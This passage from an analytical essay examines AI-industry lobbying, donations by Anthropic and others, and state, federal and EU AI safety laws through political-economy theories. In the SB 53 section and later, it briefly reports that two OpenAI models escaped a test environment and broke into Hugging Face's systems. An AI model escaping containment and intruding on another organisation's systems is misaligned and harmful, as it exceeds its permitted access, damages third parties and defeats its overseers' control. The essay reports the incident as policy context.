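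The same thing can happen in the testing-rule example if one of the three developers already does most of the tests. Suppose the strict rule would cost that developer only $5 million more, while its two rivals would pay $30 million each. The residents would gain $80 million instead of $120 million, because a third of the systems are already fairly safe. If the rule made the rivals' products more expensive or delayed them, and this moved $20 million of profit to the careful developer, that developer would gain $15 million overall. The rivals would lose $80 million between them.

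Advocates who represent a tenth of the residents would have a stake of $8 million. In the contest based on Becker's model, they would win 9 per cent of the time on their own and 22 per cent of the time if the careful developer joined them. The alliance would help the public, because total welfare is still $15 million higher with the rule. But the developer would hold 65 per cent of the alliance's stake, and if it withdrew, the advocates' chance of winning would fall back to 9 per cent.

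The developer would also stop supporting the advocates if they asked for tests that it doesn't already run, because it would have to pay as much as its rivals and would gain no customers. A company that supports regulation for commercial reasons should therefore want rules up to about the level of its own practice and resist stricter ones.

### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, and barred the network from spending the money on elections. If Public First complied, other donors paid for the $15 million campaign for Bores. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network, and the restriction did not apply to that money.

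The condition matters less than it seems to, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a network has $20 million and plans to divide it equally between public education and elections. A $20 million gift restricted to education would let it spend all its own money on elections. The condition has its full effect only if the network's other donors have also restricted their gifts, or if the network would otherwise have spent nothing on education. Still, the condition kept Anthropic's name off election ads, which proved useful in a year when voters disliked AI companies.

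Anthropic's gifts probably serve its own interests. The company already tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, so a law requiring this would cost it less than it would cost a developer starting from nothing. It sells largely to businesses, some of which may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a clear statute might suit it better than unpredictable decisions by officials. The government had stopped the launch of its Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

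Anthropic's choice of whom to fund may also serve its own interests. Public First asks for transparency, risk monitoring and protection of the public, but it does not campaign for the pause that 52 per cent of voters told CNBC they wanted. A group campaigning for a pause would directly threaten Anthropic's business, and giving $40 million to a moderate group may make it harder for a radical one to be heard.

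Other evidence suggests that the gifts reflect what Anthropic's leaders believe. Its founders left OpenAI and were warning about catastrophic risks before the company had anything to sell. They could have saved $40 million by letting other donors pay, or joined the investors behind Leading the Future. The gifts also put the company at odds with a White House that has tried to limit state AI laws, even though Anthropic wants government contracts. The strictest proposals mostly apply to the largest developers, including Anthropic, so they are a poor way to keep small competitors out.

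The two explanations are hard to separate, because a developer that really believes in testing will lose business to rivals that skip it. A rule requiring everyone to test would let it act on that belief without losing customers. It therefore has both a principled and a commercial reason to support the same law, and the size of the gift doesn't show which reason led to it. If Anthropic supported a rule that it thought would make AI safer but that cost it more than its competitors, that would be strong evidence of conviction. Its support for export controls doesn't provide that evidence, because they fit Amodei's stated fears about China and also hold back Chinese competitors.

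Bertrand and co-authors found that nonprofits' comments to agencies resembled those of their recent corporate donors, which is also relevant to Anthropic's gifts to Public First. Public First already existed and wanted stricter rules before the first gift, so Anthropic probably chose a group that agreed with it. Even so, if Anthropic and Public First recommend the same testing standard, an agency should not count them as two independent opinions.

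Anthropic announced its gifts, so an official can take them into account when she weighs what the group says. She can't do that with hidden donors, and both networks include nonprofits, which can keep their donors secret. Disclosure also doesn't help if a donor influences what a group leaves out. Anthropic's $40 million could have covered almost two thirds of the $63 million that Public First said it spent. Public First's staff wouldn't need to be told that campaigning against Anthropic could lose the group funding.

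### A public movement or a dispute within an industry

Most of the large sums on both sides come from the technology industry. Bloomberg describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". Campaign Legal Center groups OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors as "Big AI", which it describes as a tiny group using its money to drown out everyone else. This looks more like what James Q. Wilson called interest-group politics, with organised money on each side, than like a diffuse public that has overcome Olson's collective action problem.

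Campaign Legal Center's label goes too far, though, because the two networks want different laws and spent more than $20 million fighting each other over one seat in Manhattan. Competition between the networks can help residents even if neither network exists to benefit them. When one developer says that a safety test is impossible, a rival that already runs the test has the knowledge and the motive to contradict the claim, which no group of residents could do.

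But the companies compete only on questions where they disagree. As in a menu auction, residents who make no offer may have little influence. Both networks want the industry to grow, so neither has much reason to fund a campaign on lost jobs or on who should bear the cost of electricity. A proposal that would hurt every developer probably wouldn't attract tens of millions of dollars in support.

Voters were more effective where they could decide something directly. According to Stan, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Local organising is also easier around data centres than around model testing, because people who live next to a data centre have a concentrated interest in stopping it. They can see the building and hear its fans, and their neighbours have the same complaint.

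Votes also affect members of Congress, but less predictably. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI money. But HR NEWS notes that AI does not yet rank high among the issues that decide people's votes. A member who weakens a testing rule in committee may therefore lose very few votes, unless an accident or a well-funded opponent draws voters' attention to the change.

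## What AI legislation shows about who prevailed

Since 2024 American lawmakers have considered rules much like the light and strict ones in the testing-rule example. The table shows how each dispute began, what changed and where it stood in December 2026. It also includes federal attempts to override state laws, a voluntary accord and a delay in Europe.

| Measure | First proposal | What changed | Position in December 2026 | Companies on the final text |
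|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, audits, lawsuits by the state | Lawmakers cut a new agency and narrowed the lawsuits | Vetoed | Anthropic cautiously for; OpenAI, Google and Meta against |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits from 2030 | Lawmakers cut the audits | In force | Anthropic for; OpenAI against, but now wants it strengthened |
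| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | A ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, fines of up to $30 million | Disclosure replaced the ban, and the top fine fell to $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic for |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Published safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits | Lawmakers delayed most duties by a year and ruled out private lawsuits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits a year later | OpenAI and Anthropic for; TechNet against the audits |
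| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Under SB 813, protection from some lawsuits for certified developers | An audit became only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit | Signed; auditor registry due in 2027 | OpenAI for; Business Software Alliance against |
| Federal preemption | A ten-year ban on state AI laws | Later versions were shorter or narrower | No statute | Much of the industry for some version |
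| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary promises | None known | Signed, but unenforceable | Six companies signed |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Start in August 2026 | Start moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | Delay in force | Many European firms for |

### California's veto and its lighter law

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 with the support of safety advocates. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill.

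Anthropic said it would support the bill with amendments. In August 2024, lawmakers dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he said the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

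That objection cannot be the whole reason, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by size. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bills differed mainly in what developers had to do. SB 53 requires them to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down. A crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light, so his two decisions are not necessarily inconsistent.

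The law's limits became clear in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would have covered the breach OpenAI had already disclosed, and it would also have applied to OpenAI's rivals.

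### New York's bill at the governor's desk

The New York legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The final version drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the fines to a tenth of their original size. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 2 per cent of a year's revenue to 0.2 per cent.

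New York's final act still goes further than California's in some ways. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that developers will have to notify the state of a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them. That office opened a registration portal in November 2026, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit the same month.

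In both California and New York, the legislature approved strong duties and the governor then removed or blocked them. A developer that loses in the legislature needs to persuade only the governor. But governors have to consider the state's whole economy, so they might have wanted lighter rules even without lobbying.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois lawmakers based SB 315 on the California and New York laws and added a yearly independent audit. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

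CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that later amendments to the bill responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audits. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect companies' secrets. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and stated that private citizens could not sue under the act. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that two smaller duties, yearly disclosure statements and a ban on false statements, still begin in 2027.

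According to Scott Wisor, policy director at Secure AI, the law's auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). A developer could follow an inadequate framework and still release a dangerous system. Wisor called the law "a huge step forward" but wanted outsiders to judge whether a model was ready for release.

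A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate comes closer to this. It would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has divided the companies that had backed, or at least accepted, the lighter laws.

### Who may audit

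California adopted two laws on AI audits in September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary, government-approved class of auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires developers to commission an audit, so they may still assess their own systems instead.

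SB 813, as McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries their models caused. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that under the final law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. Developers therefore lost most of the legal protection in the original proposal, but OpenAI supported the final bill.

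The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate audit system in California while national and international standards were still developing. It had more to fear than OpenAI, which had already accepted compulsory audits in Illinois. The registration law covers audits under any state AI law, so it could affect many ordinary software companies.

### The attempts to override the states

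Developers and investors have wanted a single national rule more consistently than they have opposed any one state law. They lost the first large test on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to it.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists the other routes the White House then tried. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws.

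No order or proposal of this kind had the force of a statute, but the pressure may have worked in Colorado. The state had passed a law in 2024 on AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

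In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill in Congress that would have required audits of the largest AI developers twice a year in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

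In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the state laws. On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won control of both chambers, Trahan published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In under 17 months, the leading proposal had gone from a ten-year ban on state laws to a federal minimum that states could exceed.

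### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises its terms. Independent evaluators would assess frontier developers, which could pay them directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, but no federal agency could stop a model on its own authority. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

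Safety advocates, whom Anthropic usually counts as allies, were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less hostile, calling the draft "pretty reasonable", although he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write detailed rules. He also saw a respectable reason to limit those powers, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them. Anthropic had cause to worry about this after the government intervened against its models in June.

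The draft nevertheless contradicted Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* pointed out. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had always wanted any preemption to be narrow, and promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his reply and rejects it, arguing that the draft was never the strong federal standard Anthropic had demanded in return for preemption.

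This was a small victory for advocates, who won a promise about wording within days and without spending much money. Anthropic's reputation as the cautious developer gave them a way to pressure it that they would not have had otherwise.

### An accord and a delay

President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord in September 2026 that relied on the companies' own controls and outside auditors. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the companies' executives as endorsing industry self-regulation over government oversight. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it could be embarrassed but would not be fined. It could still matter if customers, insurers or courts come to treat its promises as the standard of care.

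The European Union delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as sorting job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. In 2025 executives from dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and the delay became law in 2026. Civil society groups had opposed reopening the Act. The delay did not apply to the separate duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence about the influence of frontier developers.

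### How the predictions fared

Olson's theory predicts that a few developers will defeat millions of residents who each have little at stake. The veto of SB 1047 and the rewriting of Colorado's law fit this prediction well, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois fit it badly because each puts costs on a few rich companies for the benefit of everyone else. The efforts of patrons and ambitious politicians such as Wiener and Bores can explain how these laws passed, but the theory does not predict when such people will appear.

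Olson's theory can explain even the defeat of the moratorium, apparently the strongest evidence against it, if state legislators and attorneys general count as a concentrated interest. They are few and already organised, and each has a lot to lose because preemption takes power away from them. The 203 lawmakers who signed the June letter were defending their own jobs as well as their residents. The public may have benefited from a fight between two concentrated groups.

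Becker's model predicts that opponents will weaken the most costly rules first. The ban on risky releases, the ability to shut models down and the large fines all disappeared, while the cheaper rules about publishing documents survived. But California lawmakers dropped audits in 2025, and Illinois lawmakers required them a year later with the support of two developers. The model could explain this if advocates had become stronger or audits had become cheaper, and Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, did say that enough firms could now carry them out. But the model is hard to test with these cases because it can explain both the removal and the return of audits.

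Menu auctions lead to compromise when both sides are organised and bid truthfully, and Illinois is the clearest example. Advocates got the audits, developers got protection for their secrets, most duties started later, and both sides supported the result. The model is useful here even if nobody paid for a policy. A governor who wants to show that a law will not drive companies away may value a developer's endorsement more than a donation. When Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if lawmakers changed it, it was in effect proposing a contribution schedule, with an endorsement for one version and none for another.

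The model also fits the failure of the June draft in Congress. Trading audits for a freeze on state laws might have suited the sponsors and some developers, but a menu auction only serves those who take part. State lawmakers, unions and consumer groups would have lost from the trade, and they had enough influence to stop it once they knew. The model explains Congress less well, because it assumes a single policymaker who can deliver whatever she chooses.

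Theories of strategic support predict laws that large firms can live with, and nearly every enacted law fits. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 in 2025 but supported a similar law with audits in Illinois in 2026. By then it had to comply with California's law anyway, so another law built on the same template was less of a burden. It also told Illinois senators that California, New York and Illinois could create "a de facto national direction of travel". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states' laws and forbids local governments in Illinois to regulate AI.

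Strategic support need not mean keeping out small competitors. The thresholds in these laws spare smaller firms, which counts against the warning about entrenchment in *Law Proofing the Future*. Other state laws may still burden them. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, told a panel in December that conflicting state laws were especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

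Becker's model, the menu auction and strategic support all predict light rules like SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, so the content of those laws doesn't show which theory is right. The companies' behaviour is a little more informative. In Becker's model, developers should fight a rule until it passes, whereas companies that gain from a rule should ask for it before anyone forces it on them. OpenAI fought SB 53 and Anthropic endorsed it, so their responses support different theories. Massachusetts may be a better test, because evaluations every four months go well beyond what most developers have already accepted by law.

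### Explanations that do not need lobbying

Public opinion is an obvious alternative explanation. In the NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Trahan's change of position soon after the election suggests that votes mattered, although the Democrats had many other reasons for winning. Public opinion explains less about details such as whether a developer has 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident.

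The breakouts of July 2026 came too late to explain most of the state laws. Newsom had signed SB 53 ten months earlier, Hochul had signed the final RAISE Act in March, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The breakouts better explain later events. Within weeks, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, and on 18 September Newsom ordered experts to study a government-verified "kill switch", evaluators inside frontier companies and incident reports that cover loss of control. Earlier events may also have helped in Illinois, where Didech mentioned an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, as well as Mythos, a Claude model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public.

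Federal deadlock gave the states a reason to act. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state Senate, said that Illinois was not willing to wait for Congress. Once state laws had passed, deadlock helped keep them in place, as it had helped developers when there were no rules. It has also spared developers a strict national law, so it does not favour one side everywhere.

The governors also had their own ambitions. Pritzker accused many in Congress of being "captive to special interests", Hochul called New York's approach a national model, and Newsom's office called the auditor laws the first of their kind. All three are Democrats, and from 2025 they faced a Republican president who was trying to limit state AI laws, so signing one was also a way of opposing him. Newsom had no such opponent in the White House when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The change of president can explain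 why he later signed SB 53 about as well as that bill's weaker text can.

Party politics cannot fully explain these outcomes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, wrote a bill in 2026 with the same size thresholds as the other states' laws. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which died in the Senate. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

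### Why so few laws cannot isolate the effect of lobbying

The Utah and Illinois bills are the closest thing in this record to a controlled comparison, because they covered the same kind of developer in the same year. One failed and the other passed with no House votes against it. But the states differed in their governing party, in the White House's intervention and in the details of their bills, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of lobbying from the effects of these differences.

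More cases would help only if they were independent. Suppose developers would win half of such disputes without lobbying and 70 per cent with it. With lobbying, they would win seven of ten independent disputes on average. But they would win seven or more 17 per cent of the time without lobbying, and five or fewer 15 per cent of the time with it. Researchers would need nearly 50 disputes to tell the two rates apart reliably. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, so the three states' laws provide less evidence than three independent decisions would.

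CCIA found 1,134 state AI bills and 131 enacted laws in 2025 alone. The laws cover matters as different as faked images and hiring software. Companies lobbying on one may have no interest in another, so pooling the laws would enlarge the sample but change the question being studied.

Researchers would also have to choose a baseline for deciding who won, because SB 53 was a victory for developers compared with SB 1047 but a defeat compared with no law. Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even if no company had contacted him, and he might have signed it if Anthropic had been the only company to do so.

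If companies lobby hardest where they expect strict laws, heavy lobbying will also appear alongside strict laws and seem to have failed. The most useful evidence is often private. A position letter shows what a company was willing to request in public, but the RAISE Act changed most in negotiations between the governor's office and legislative leaders. A researcher with notes from those meetings could at least see which changes companies had requested and which Governor Hochul had wanted before they asked.
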